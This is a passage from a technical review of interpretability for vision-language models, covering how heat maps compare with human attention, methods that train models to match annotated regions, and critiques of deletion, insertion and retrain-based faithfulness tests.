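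Ryu and Wallraven computed heat maps for three open VLMs by multiplying each input value by its gradient. They added up the scores within each of seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people, road surface and sky, divided by area, and ranked the regions. They chose this over a point-by-point comparison with gaze because such maps are sparse and speckled. The method tests only whether the same kinds of region ranked high for the model and the drivers. Even by this measure, the best open model, InternVL-3, agreed with the drivers less than the drivers agreed with one another, at every distance from the event.

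Agreement was also only weakly related to accuracy. Prompts that told the models what to watch for improved the open models' predictions by about 7% but did not change InternVL-3's agreement with the drivers. Ryu and Wallraven compared agreement on videos where a model did well with agreement on videos where it did badly, in six combinations of guidance and video type. The difference was significant only for ordinary driving with prompt guidance, where the mean Kendall's τ was 0.481 for the high-accuracy videos and 0.355 for the others. Videos that ended in an accident showed no significant difference.

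The simplest way to record attention is to ask people which parts of an image mattered to them, without tracking a mouse or their eyes. *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided images into 12 × 12 patches and asked people yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" People then picked the three patches that had most influenced their answer, but could pass if the object was absent or covered too many patches to choose from. Sixty annotators, all with at least a master's-level background in computer science or statistics, made 6,000 annotations. After a vote among the annotators of each image, 891 images remained, each with three patches. These patches are self-reported, and when a snowboard is visible, they will mostly be patches of the snowboard.

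Zhu and colleagues score a heat map by the distance from its hottest patch to the nearest of the three human patches. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open VLM, this distance averaged 0.905 patch widths with their own method, which hides random sets of patches, and 3.642 with LVLM-Interpret, an earlier tool that displays the model's attention. Results for three other models were similar.

They report no figure for agreement between annotators or for a map that always marks the central patch. If the human patches were spread evenly over the grid, such a map would be about 4.6 patch widths from any one of them on average. It would do better with three patches to choose from, and better again if the objects tended to lie near the middle, as they do in most photographs. The earlier tool's 3.6 may therefore be no better than always marking the centre, but the new method's 0.9 almost certainly is better.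 The new method's maps are therefore good at finding the object named in the question, which need not be what the model relied on.

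## Training models to look where people look

When a model's heat maps disagree with human attention, researchers can train the model until the two agree, hoping that a model whose maps highlight the right evidence will also use that evidence.

The work began because models for visual questions were known to often answer from the words alone. A model trained mostly on yellow bananas may answer "yellow" to "What color are the bananas?" even when the picture shows green ones. VQA-CP penalizes this habit by rearranging the VQA questions so that the answer statistics differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport ..." might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

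### HINT

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, proposed Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT). Their model, UpDn, receives an image as a set of boxes around detected objects, with one vector per box. They took human attention maps from VQA-HAT, which cover about 6% of the VQA questions, and gave each box a human importance score. With $E_{in}$ and $E_{out}$ as the average values of the human map inside and outside the box, the score is

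$$s = \frac{E_{in}}{E_{in}+E_{out}}$$

The model's own importance score for box $r$ is the gradient of the correct answer's score $o$ with respect to the box's vector $P^r$, summed over the vector's entries:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

The two sets of scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only their order. Let $M$ be the set of all pairs of boxes that the model and the human map rank in opposite orders. The training loss is

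$$L = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in M} |\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r| + \lambda L_{task}$$

where $L_{task}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the human map ranks the ground above the player, but the model's scores are 0.3 for the ground and 0.5 for the player, this pair adds 0.2 to the loss.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. On new images, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human ones rose from −0.09 to 0.18. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients, accuracy barely changed, at 39.4%. They explain that later layers need not use what the attention selects. As evidence, they hid each boxed region of the image in turn and measured the effect on the answer, which had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores and 0.10 with the attention weights.

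The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3% on yes-or-no questions, fell slightly on questions about numbers, and rose only from 43.0% to 45.9% on the remaining questions. Better use of the image should have improved counting too, because counting depends heavily on finding the right objects.

### Irrelevant and random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human maps were responsible for the gain. They trained UpDn with HINT again, along with three versions that used the wrong regions. In the first, they inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant boxes counted as the most relevant. In the second, they gave each box a random score, and in the third, they drew new random scores in every pass through the training data.

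| Regions used in training | Test accuracy, VQA-CP (%) | Training accuracy, VQA-CP (%) | Rank correlation with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 0.011 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 0.102 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 71.2 | −0.005 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 0.051 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 71.9 | 0.057 |
| None, with all answers pushed towards zero on 1% of the data | 48.9 | 78.0 | −0.105 |

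The wrong regions worked as well as the human ones. The same was true of Self-Critical Reasoning, a related method whose versions all scored between 49.1% and 49.2%. The differences between versions were not statistically significant for either method. The HINT versions also tended to get the same questions right. The one trained on human regions agreed with each of the others on about 90% of the test questions.

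Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the VQA-CP training data, but "yes" is more common in the test data. A model that loses its preference for "no" will therefore do better on the test, which would explain why the gains were concentrated in yes-or-no questions. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by dropping the regions and adding a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying the penalty to just 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

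Training on the human regions gave the model's maps the highest correlation with human attention but did not improve its accuracy. Even then, for 70% of its correct answers, the box with the highest gradient score was not among the three most relevant boxes according to the human maps.

### Two replies

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) designed *VisFIS* to pass the random-region test. They trained the model to answer from the relevant objects alone, to give low-confidence answers when it received only irrelevant objects, to give irrelevant objects low importance, and to match the human importance scores. They measured accuracy on test questions whose answer statistics differed from those in training. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with VisFIS and fell to 33.3% with random regions. On questions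 with VQA-HAT maps, it rose from 28.8% to 31.2% with VisFIS and fell to 27.5% with random regions.

Training with random regions lowered accuracy below the starting point, so part of the gap between 43.8% and 33.3% comes from the harm they did. A fairer comparison is with a model trained without any human labels, on scenes with randomly chosen objects hidden. That model reached 39.1%, which is 4.7 points lower than the model trained with the correct regions. This is good evidence that annotations can help a model, at least in simple scenes.

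This result is weaker evidence that human-like maps were the reason. The full VisFIS model's maps agreed less with the annotations than the untreated model's did, with rank correlations of 0.23 and 0.29. Training on map agreement alone raised the correlation to 0.37 and accuracy to 41.6%. Removing the objects that the map ranked highest then lowered the model's confidence by 35 points, compared with 48 before, so the map had become less faithful by this test. It had become more faithful by the test of keeping only those objects, which lowered confidence by 27 points instead of 35.

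Ying and colleagues also compared individual answers. When maps were among the most faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the map agreed closely with the annotations and about 12.5% of the time if it agreed least. When maps were unfaithful, agreement was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. They conclude that agreement alone should not count as evidence of correct reasoning.

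In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that earlier experiments gave such training little chance to work. UpDn's only visual input is the output of an object detector, and that output contained everything needed for the answer for just 30% of the GQA training questions they used. If the detector has labelled a cow "horse", training the model to rely on that box can't teach it to recognize a cow. They added missing objects and corrected mislabelled ones in the training data, then tested on questions for which the necessary information was present. Under shifted answer statistics, HINT raised accuracy from 62.5% to 64.2% with the corrections, but lowered it from 55.9% to 54.8% without them. VisFIS gained 6.3 points with the corrections and 1.7 without them. On VQA-HAT, however, the corrections brought no consistent benefit, possibly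 because its questions refer less directly to particular objects.

### Saliency-R1

The current version of the idea uses reinforcement learning, in which a VLM writes several responses to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for heat maps that fall inside annotated boxes. It uses the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM.

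They needed a map that costs almost nothing to compute, since training requires one for every response. They split what each attention head adds at the position that produces a token into a share from every earlier position. The contribution of visual token $p$ to the logit of a token $y$ is

$$c_p = \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \alpha^{l}_{j,p}\, W^{l,j}_o W^{l,j}_v\, h^{l-1}_p \cdot e_y$$

$h^{l-1}_p$ is the vector at position $p$ as it enters layer $l$, and $\alpha^l_{j,p}$ is the attention weight that head $j$ gives it. The two $W$ matrices turn the vector into what the head adds, and $e_y$ converts that into a logit. Gong and colleagues set negative contributions to zero. The model has already computed most of these quantities, so making the map takes no extra run. However, the map leaves out everything that reaches the answer indirectly through other positions.

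The model generates its reasoning before its answer, so they replace $\alpha$ with the attention from the reasoning to the image multiplied by the attention from the answer to the reasoning, as in attention rollout. They then add up the maps for all answer tokens.

The alignment reward is the fraction of the heat map's total value inside the annotated box. A response also earns one point if another language model judges its answer correct, and one for the right format. If two correct, well-formatted responses have 30% and 20% of their maps' total value in the box, they earn 2.3 and 2.2, and training favours the first.

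Gong and colleagues first trained the models on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning, then applied the rewards to 8,080 questions with boxes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 65.1% to 66.0% after training on the reasoning examples, then to 68.6% after training with the rewards. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.2% on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, but fell from 82.8% to 81.8% on MMBench, a general test. Reinforcement learning without the alignment reward gave an average 1.5% lower than the full method, so the alignment reward accounts for less than half of the total gain.

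A model trained on the alignment reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full method. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that models attending to the right region tend to answer correctly. But reinforcement learning can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to the content of the reward, which recalls Shrestha and colleagues' finding. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines cases in which language models improve even with random rewards. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs by reinforcement learning without visual information, then tested them with images. These models recovered about half of the usual benchmark gain at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion. Gong and colleagues' ablations remove the alignment reward, use it alone or change how the map is built, but they don't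 show whether boxes in the wrong places would have worked as well.

### Does overlap with a box measure faithfulness?

Gong and colleagues use "faithfulness" in two senses. When choosing a map method, they use deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the map's highest-ranked pixels and measure support for the model's original output. Support is scaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image 100. Removing the top 5% of pixels from COCO photographs lowered the score to 71.0 with their map, 76.4 with the next best method and 84.4 with raw attention. Restoring the top 30% to a blank canvas raised it to 45.2, about level with the best competitor's 45.7. Their map is therefore reasonably faithful by these tests. But they ran the tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before the alignment training, so the results don't show whether the map stayed faithful once it became a training target.

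For the reasoning itself, they measure faithfulness by overlap with the annotated boxes. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against this, since a box marks what the model should use. Suppose an annotator draws a box around the ground for "What kind of tennis court is this?", and the model answers "clay" because it recognizes a tournament's name on a banner. A faithful map would mark the banner and earn almost no alignment reward, while a map of the ground would earn the full reward despite misrepresenting what the model used. Overlap is a fair measure of faithful reasoning only if the map is faithful and the box contains all the evidence that could support the answer.

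The reward can also give a high score to an answer that draws on the image directly and bypasses the written reasoning, although Gong and colleagues expect such answers to score low. The score is a ratio, so it stays high if the visual information that passes through the reasoning comes from the box, even when there is very little of it.

One of their experiments tests reliance without using a map. They added noise to the image either inside or outside the boxes, and report that the trained model depended more on the inside and less on the outside than the original did. But the trained model was also more accurate on clean images, at 74.4% against 70.8%. Relative to each model's clean accuracy, the trained model always lost at least as much accuracy as the original, whether the noise was inside or outside the boxes. The experiment is compatible with greater reliance on the boxes but does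 not show reduced reliance on the background.

### CAMAL

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish "alignment", the heat map's overlap with the object, from "faithfulness", the effect of the marked pixels on the output. They tested six image classifiers on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, and trained agents to play a shooting game, so their results do not carry over directly to VLMs. During training, they compute a Grad-CAM map for each image and add a penalty equal to the map's average value outside the object's outline minus its average value inside.

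Alignment rose much more than faithfulness. For one classifier on the pet photographs, the overlap between map and outline (their shared area divided by their combined area) rose from 7.9% with ordinary training to 79.9%. Across all classifiers and datasets, the deletion score improved by 13.6% and the insertion score by 6.4%. Some of that improvement may come from the new shape of the maps, because when a map fills the outline, deleting its top pixels removes the whole animal.

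Hundal and colleagues also trained classifiers on regions derived from CLIP, an older model that matches images with text. These regions were often fragmentary or misplaced, so the comparison is something like Shrestha and colleagues' control. On the pet photographs, the same type of classifier reached an overlap of 80.2% when trained on outlines and 3.2% when trained on the CLIP regions, but its accuracy was nearly the same (85.5% and 85.9%). Across all 18 combinations of classifier and dataset, each kind of training produced the more accurate classifier about half the time.

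In the deletion test, CAMAL did 39% better than the classifiers trained on CLIP regions, but only 13.6% better than ordinary training. Maps trained on these poor regions thus appear to have been less faithful than untrained maps, although the classifiers trained on CLIP regions were about as accurate as CAMAL's.

### Controls for a map used as a training target

A heat map is computed from a model's internal values, so training can produce the desired map without a matching change in how the model reaches its answer. In Saliency-R1, reinforcement learning adjusts the query and value parts of the attention layers, from which the map is computed. The map counts only information that passes from the image through the reasoning to the answer. The model could therefore earn more reward by passing information about the background through the words of the question, a path the map leaves out. It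 could also mention the object in the box more often while basing its answer on something else.

The most direct way to check whether an accuracy gain depends on the annotations is to replace the annotated regions with random ones. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version for reinforcement learning. It replaces the true region in each image with random patches of the same total area, and scores every response to that image against the same patches. The reward is then as consistent as the real one but unrelated to the image's content. If accuracy rises as much as it does with the true regions, the gain does not depend on where those regions are.

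Even if the true regions give better results, the benefit may come from the annotations rather than the map. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which trains models to click on the right part of a screen, checks this with a control model trained with the same boxes but no map. In half of the control's training examples, everything outside a slightly enlarged box is blurred or blanked out, and the model learns from the correct action as usual.

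To test whether training has changed what the model relies on, one has to alter images after the model is trained, without using its maps to choose what to alter. One can hide the annotated region and, separately, an equally large region elsewhere, then compare the losses in accuracy with those of a model trained on random regions. A model that has learned to rely on the annotated evidence should lose more accuracy than the comparison model when that evidence is hidden, and less when the other region is hidden. If its maps have moved into the annotated regions but its losses are the same as the comparison model's, training has changed the maps but not what the model relies on.

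## Deletion and insertion tests on free-text answers

Deletion and insertion tests alter an image's regions in the order a heat map ranks them. A deletion test removes the highest-scored regions first and measures how fast support for the model's original answer falls. An insertion test starts from a blurred, blank or noisy baseline image and restores the highest-scored regions first. If the map is faithful, support should fall quickly under deletion and return quickly under insertion.

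Petsiuk and colleagues designed the usual deletion and insertion tests for image classifiers. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted the tests and an attribution method called iGOS++ to free-text answers. They treat good scores as proof that their maps are reliable enough to support further conclusions, so those conclusions depend on the tests being valid. They conclude, for example, that the maps disagree with the human maps in VQA-HAT and that models sometimes answer correctly from irrelevant regions.

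### The area under the curve

Xing and colleagues scale support for the answer so that the intact image scores 1 and the baseline image scores 0. They record the score after each step and summarize the curve by the area under it. For $n$ equal steps with scores $s_0, \dots, s_n$, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_{i-1}+s_i}{2}$$

Suppose a model answers "clay" to the question about the tennis court, and we remove a quarter of the image at a time, starting with the regions a map ranks highest. With a map that ranks the ground first, the model's support for "clay" goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.375. With a map that ranks the player first, support goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the area is 0.625. A lower area is better for deletion, so the map that ranks the ground first does better. For insertion, a higher area is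 better. If support goes from 0 to 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 as the quarters are restored, the area is 0.775.

The chance level for the area under the deletion curve depends on the model and the picture, because removing random patches may ruin an answer almost at once or leave it intact until late. The only way to find it is to run the test on random maps as well, rather than assume 0.5, the area under a straight line from 1 to 0.

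### One score for a whole answer

When asked who painted a picture, the open VLM LLaVA-1.5 answered, "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." When Xing and colleagues blurred the picture completely, the model named Vincent van Gogh instead. But most of the original answer does not depend on the picture. Grammar makes "was" and "by" likely, and after the first piece of "Leonardo" the model can complete the name from memory. Averaging over all the tokens would therefore hide the picture's effect on that first piece.

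They therefore compute the probability of each token of the original answer twice, once with the image $I$ and once with the baseline image $\tilde I$, keeping the question $Q$ and the preceding words of the answer the same. The log-likelihood ratio of token $a_t$ is

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde I, Q)$$

If the first token of "Leonardo" had a probability of 0.8 with the picture and 0.02 without it, its log-ratio would be log 40, or about 3.7. If the next token had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, its log-ratio would be about 0.01. Xing and colleagues keep the tokens whose log-ratio exceeds a threshold and add up their log-probabilities to get the score $f$ used in both tests.

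The tests always leave out the first token of the answer because it mostly sets the form of the sentence. This works for full sentences, but in a one-word answer such as "Clay", the first token may be the only one that depends on the image.

Selecting tokens this way helped a little. On MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that an older vision model confuses, LLaVA-1.5's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.366 with the selected tokens and 0.403 with the whole sentence. On MMStar, another benchmark, the whole sentence did slightly better on deletion (0.286 against 0.292) but worse on insertion (0.906 against 0.953).

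### Finding the map by optimization

iGOS++ searches for the map that does best at deletion and insertion. It uses a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the corresponding pixel of the baseline image:

$$\Phi(I,\tilde I,M) = I\odot M + \tilde I\odot(1-M)$$

In the version for VLMs, the search minimizes

$$f\big(\Phi(I,\tilde I,M)\big) - f\big(\Phi(I,\tilde I,1-M)\big) + g(M)$$

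The first term removes the pixels with low mask values, so support for the answer should be low. The second reverses the mask to show only those pixels, so support should be high. If the model needs the ground to answer the tennis court question, a mask that is 0 on the ground and 1 elsewhere would do well on both terms. The map is therefore hottest where $M$ is lowest. The penalty $g$ keeps the marked area small and smooth. It also contains a term that fades out during the search, which makes the early steps less likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

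The original iGOS++ used separate masks for deletion and insertion. Xing and colleagues merged them, which cut the average time per image from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds and made most scores slightly worse. They apply the mask to the image before any encoder processes it, so the method also works on VLMs with several vision encoders. However, it needs gradients through the whole model.

### Results on three models

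Before comparing methods, Xing and colleagues discarded questions on which the image made little difference, keeping only those for which all the models showed a clear gap in probability between the image and the baseline. That left roughly 100 questions in MMVP (35%), 700 in MMStar (47%) and 900 in CV-Bench (34%).

Some such filter is necessary because the scaling divides by the gap between the intact image and the baseline, which makes the scores erratic when the gap is close to zero. But the filter excludes more than half of each benchmark, including the questions that a model answers from the words alone, where a convincing heat map would mislead a reader most.

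The table gives deletion and insertion scores for the remaining questions. Relevancy propagation, by Chefer and colleagues, and IIA (iterated integrated attributions) are both based on gradients. Neither works on Cambrian, because some of its vision encoders are not transformers.

| Model | Method | Deletion, MMVP | Deletion, MMStar | Deletion, CV-Bench | Insertion, MMVP | Insertion, MMStar | Insertion, CV-Bench |
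|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.651 | 0.441 | 0.372 | 0.587 |
| | Relevancy propagation | 0.778 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.418 | 0.283 | 0.461 |
| | IIA | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.457 | 0.805 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| | Adapted iGOS++ | 0.366 | 0.292 | 0.402 | 0.811 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.406 | 0.443 | 0.501 | 0.550 | 0.562 |
| | Relevancy propagation | 0.528 | 0.575 | 0.594 | 0.589 | 0.620 | 0.630 |
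| | IIA | 0.576 | 0.621 | 0.660 | 0.551 | 0.578 | 0.553 |
| | Adapted iGOS++ | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.295 | 0.778 | 0.870 | 0.924 |
| Cambrian-8B | Grad-CAM | 0.416 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.656 | 0.599 |
| | Adapted iGOS++ | 0.375 | 0.334 | 0.340 | 0.657 | 0.860 | 0.849 |

The optimized maps rank first in every case, but the order of the other methods changes with the model, so a method's score on one VLM is evidently a poor guide to its score on another. For example, IIA nearly matches the optimized maps on LLaVA-1.5 and MMVP but has the worst deletion scores on LLaVA-OneVision, where Grad-CAM ranks second.

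Relevancy propagation does surprisingly badly on LLaVA-1.5, with a deletion score of 0.869, which means that the answer kept most of its support until most of the image was gone. Xing and colleagues give no scores for random maps, so it is hard to say whether this is worse than chance. In *AnswerMap*, by contrast, relevancy propagation did much better than a random choice of cells. That experiment used a newer model and removed only an eighth of the image, so both results may be right.

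### A method scored on what it optimizes

The search minimizes support for the answer when the marked pixels are removed and maximizes it when only those pixels are shown. The deletion and insertion tests measure nearly the same quantity, with the same selected tokens and the same blurred baseline. Grad-CAM and relevancy propagation don't optimize for this quantity, so it is unsurprising that the optimized maps scored better.

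The scores show that blurring the marked regions lowers the model's support for the selected tokens, and that sharpening only those regions restores it. This describes the model's behaviour only on partly blurred images. A search over many masks can also find a blur pattern that disrupts the model's output for reasons unrelated to what the blur hides. The smoothness penalty makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

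A fairer comparison would use measures that the search did not optimize. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which trains an attribution method for image classifiers, averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred baselines. It also tracks how often the classifier stays correct as the highest- or lowest-ranked regions are removed. These additions help, but they also rely on removing pixels in order of rank.

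### The choice of baseline image

With LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, Xing and colleagues obtained an insertion score of 0.811 with a blurred baseline, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image. By comparison, the optimized map led IIA by 0.006 on the same questions. Deletion scores varied less, from 0.366 with blur to 0.407 with a blank image, and on CV-Bench noise gave a slightly better deletion score than blur.

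The baseline affects these figures because it determines which tokens count, what replaces missing pixels during the search, and which image scores 0. Xing and colleagues prefer blur because it departs least from natural images. However, blur removes detail but leaves colour. A blurred clay court is still orange, so the model may still answer "clay" with no sharp pixels. The token would then fall below the threshold, or the question would drop out of the sample, even though the model had relied on the ground. With a blank baseline, the same token would probably count.

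In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that their ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on the baseline. They show that this happens even in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose two pixels have weights 3 and 1 and values 0.1 and 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 0.3 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the second matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models a zero baseline favours occlusion, RISE and gradients multiplied by the input, while added noise favours plain gradients. The choice of baseline therefore affects what the test measures, and there may be no neutral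 choice.

Insertion rankings were steadier than deletion rankings across 11 baselines because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from anything in the training data. This is worrying because a map can score well at those steps by quickly making the image look normal again, regardless of what the classifier relied on in the intact image. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

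Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information without making the image abnormal, and no existing baseline did both. A classifier even gave confident labels to images consisting only of a baseline. Filling the removed regions with a generative model also failed to solve the problem. They propose a baseline image computed separately for each classifier so that the layer before its output stays at zero. They report that it balances the two goals better, but for classifiers rather than VLMs.

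### Retraining on altered images

A model may fail on a partly blanked picture because it has never seen one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with the average colour. A classifier trained on intact photographs labelled 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly, compared with 76.68% of intact ones. A classifier trained from the start on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so much of the information was still in the pictures, but the original classifier could not use it.

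The ROAR (remove and retrain) test removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the result, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels could not replace. Several popular ranking methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random rankings on this test.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five training runs for each combination, or 1,350 runs in total. Retraining a VLM that many times is impractical. The retrained classifier is also no longer the model that the map was supposed to explain, and it may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues recognized this limit, and also that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant piece of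 information has been removed.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. Suppose a classifier must identify whether an object is on the left or the right, and the object is blanked out because a good map highlights it. A retrained classifier can then infer the answer from the position of the blank area. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network that saw only the shapes of the removed areas reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

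The ROAD (remove and debias) test hides the holes by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise. With a fixed fill colour, the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and the least important first did not agree (a rank correlation of −0.01 with retraining). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 or more. ROAD took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

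*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map can score better on ROAR and ROAD without becoming more informative about the model. Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished maps, which cannot add information about the classifier, yet the blurred map beat the original in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurring probably helps because it turns scattered pixels into solid patches. On bird photographs, a retrained classifier reached 71.0% accuracy when half the image was removed as random pixels, but only 28.2% when the same area was removed as a single random rectangle. Christian and colleagues found that smoothing also raises agreement with human gaze, so a smoother map can score better on both faithfulness and human agreement for reasons unrelated to the model.

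Song and colleagues also give an example in which each image has two pixels and only the left-hand one determines the correct label, but the model mistakenly relies on the right-hand one. A faithful map marks the right-hand pixel. Removing that pixel doesn't lower a retrained model's accuracy, because the left-hand one still determines the label. A map that always marks the left-hand pixel gets a better ROAR score, even though it misdescribes the model. ROAR thus favours maps that show what is useful for the task, which is close to the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

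### Recent changes to the tests for VLMs

Later work has mostly tried to make the altered images less damaging. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the existing model so that altered inputs are less foreign to it, instead of training new models. For VLMs, the simplest change is to remove less of the image. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports scores for only the top 10, 20 and 30% of the image, before large masks and unnatural baselines dominate the result. Gong and colleagues also stop at 30%. This restriction is sensible when the evidence is a single object, but it can miss evidence spread over most of the scene.

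*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a test for longer written reasoning. The text stays fixed, and the vision encoder re-encodes the altered picture at each of up to 20 steps. Re-encoding matters because removing visual tokens after encoding would leave traces of the missing region in neighbouring tokens. Another version of the test removes words of the question along with parts of the image.

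Another approach is to edit the image so that it still looks natural. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes whole objects from photographs with an image generator and measures how 19 VLMs' descriptions change. A generator may paint in something misleading or alter other parts of the picture, so the study repeats the experiment with a different type of generator. The main findings held, including that the models depended more than people did on an object's size and central position. This makes it unlikely that an artefact of one generator explains the findings, though it does not prove that the edits are neutral.

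In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) edited X-rays to establish which region a model needed before they scored any heat map. They asked six VLMs yes-or-no questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an editing model removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the edit affected only the area outside the box. This left 3,940 cases across the six models and two ways of answering. They then converted each heat map into a box and measured its overlap with the verified box (shared area divided by combined area).

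None of the 11 existing methods did well consistently. When models answered directly in ImaGenome, one of the three X-ray collections, overlap with the verified boxes was only 2.7% for attention rollout, 19.2% for RISE and 22.2% for occlusion. Gradient-weighted attention scored highest, at 39.2%, but its boxes contained 99.9% of the verified area and were apparently almost as large as the image. In a collection with smaller marked regions, the same method scored 7.7%.

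Xiong and colleagues' own method, which blanks out anatomical regions such as the left lung one at a time, scored 54.3% on ImaGenome. Part of its advantage there may come from using ImaGenome's own list of regions. On the collection with smaller regions, it scored 14.9%, only slightly above occlusion's 13.6%.

The filter gives much better grounds for trusting the boxes than an expert's opinion alone. It shows that the model needs something in the box, but not that the model uses everything in it, so a precise map of a small detail could score badly. Nor does it show whether the box alone is enough for the answer. The filter also removes every case in which the model relied on the wrong part of the X-ray. Doctors would particularly want a heat map to reveal those cases, and the benchmark cannot show whether any method does.

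### Dense and sparse maps

Deletion and insertion use only the order of a map's scores. If an answer depends about equally on 50 patches and a map gives them nearly equal scores, small errors in the scores will shuffle their order. A map with a few sharp peaks is less affected, provided the peaks are in the right places.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this problem with text-only language models. Huang and Chan's attribution method, Grad-ELLM, spreads its scores over many words. It did well on deletion but less well on insertion. They blame noise in the order of the words for the weaker insertion result. This explanation favors their method, but the underlying concern is reasonable.

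An existing alternative keeps each word at random with a probability equal to its score, then measures how much the model's output changes. A companion measure removes words with those probabilities instead. Huang and Chan noticed that maps with higher average scores keep more words and so disturb the output less. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with about 20 for several gradient-based methods. Random scores got 0.132 on the first measure, while DeepLIFT, one of the gradient-based methods, got 0.087.

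To correct this, they raise all of a map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every map keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 keep 60% of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16, which keep 38% on average. Squaring preserves the order of the scores, and nearly equal scores still mean nearly equal importance. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

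With this control, random scores fell to last place on the measure of keeping words. But on the measure of removing words, they did as well as several established methods, and most methods beat them only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both language models, but on one of them its lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the values were unusually large. Without BoolQ, its average would be 0.550, behind 0.568 for a method that blanks out one word at a time.

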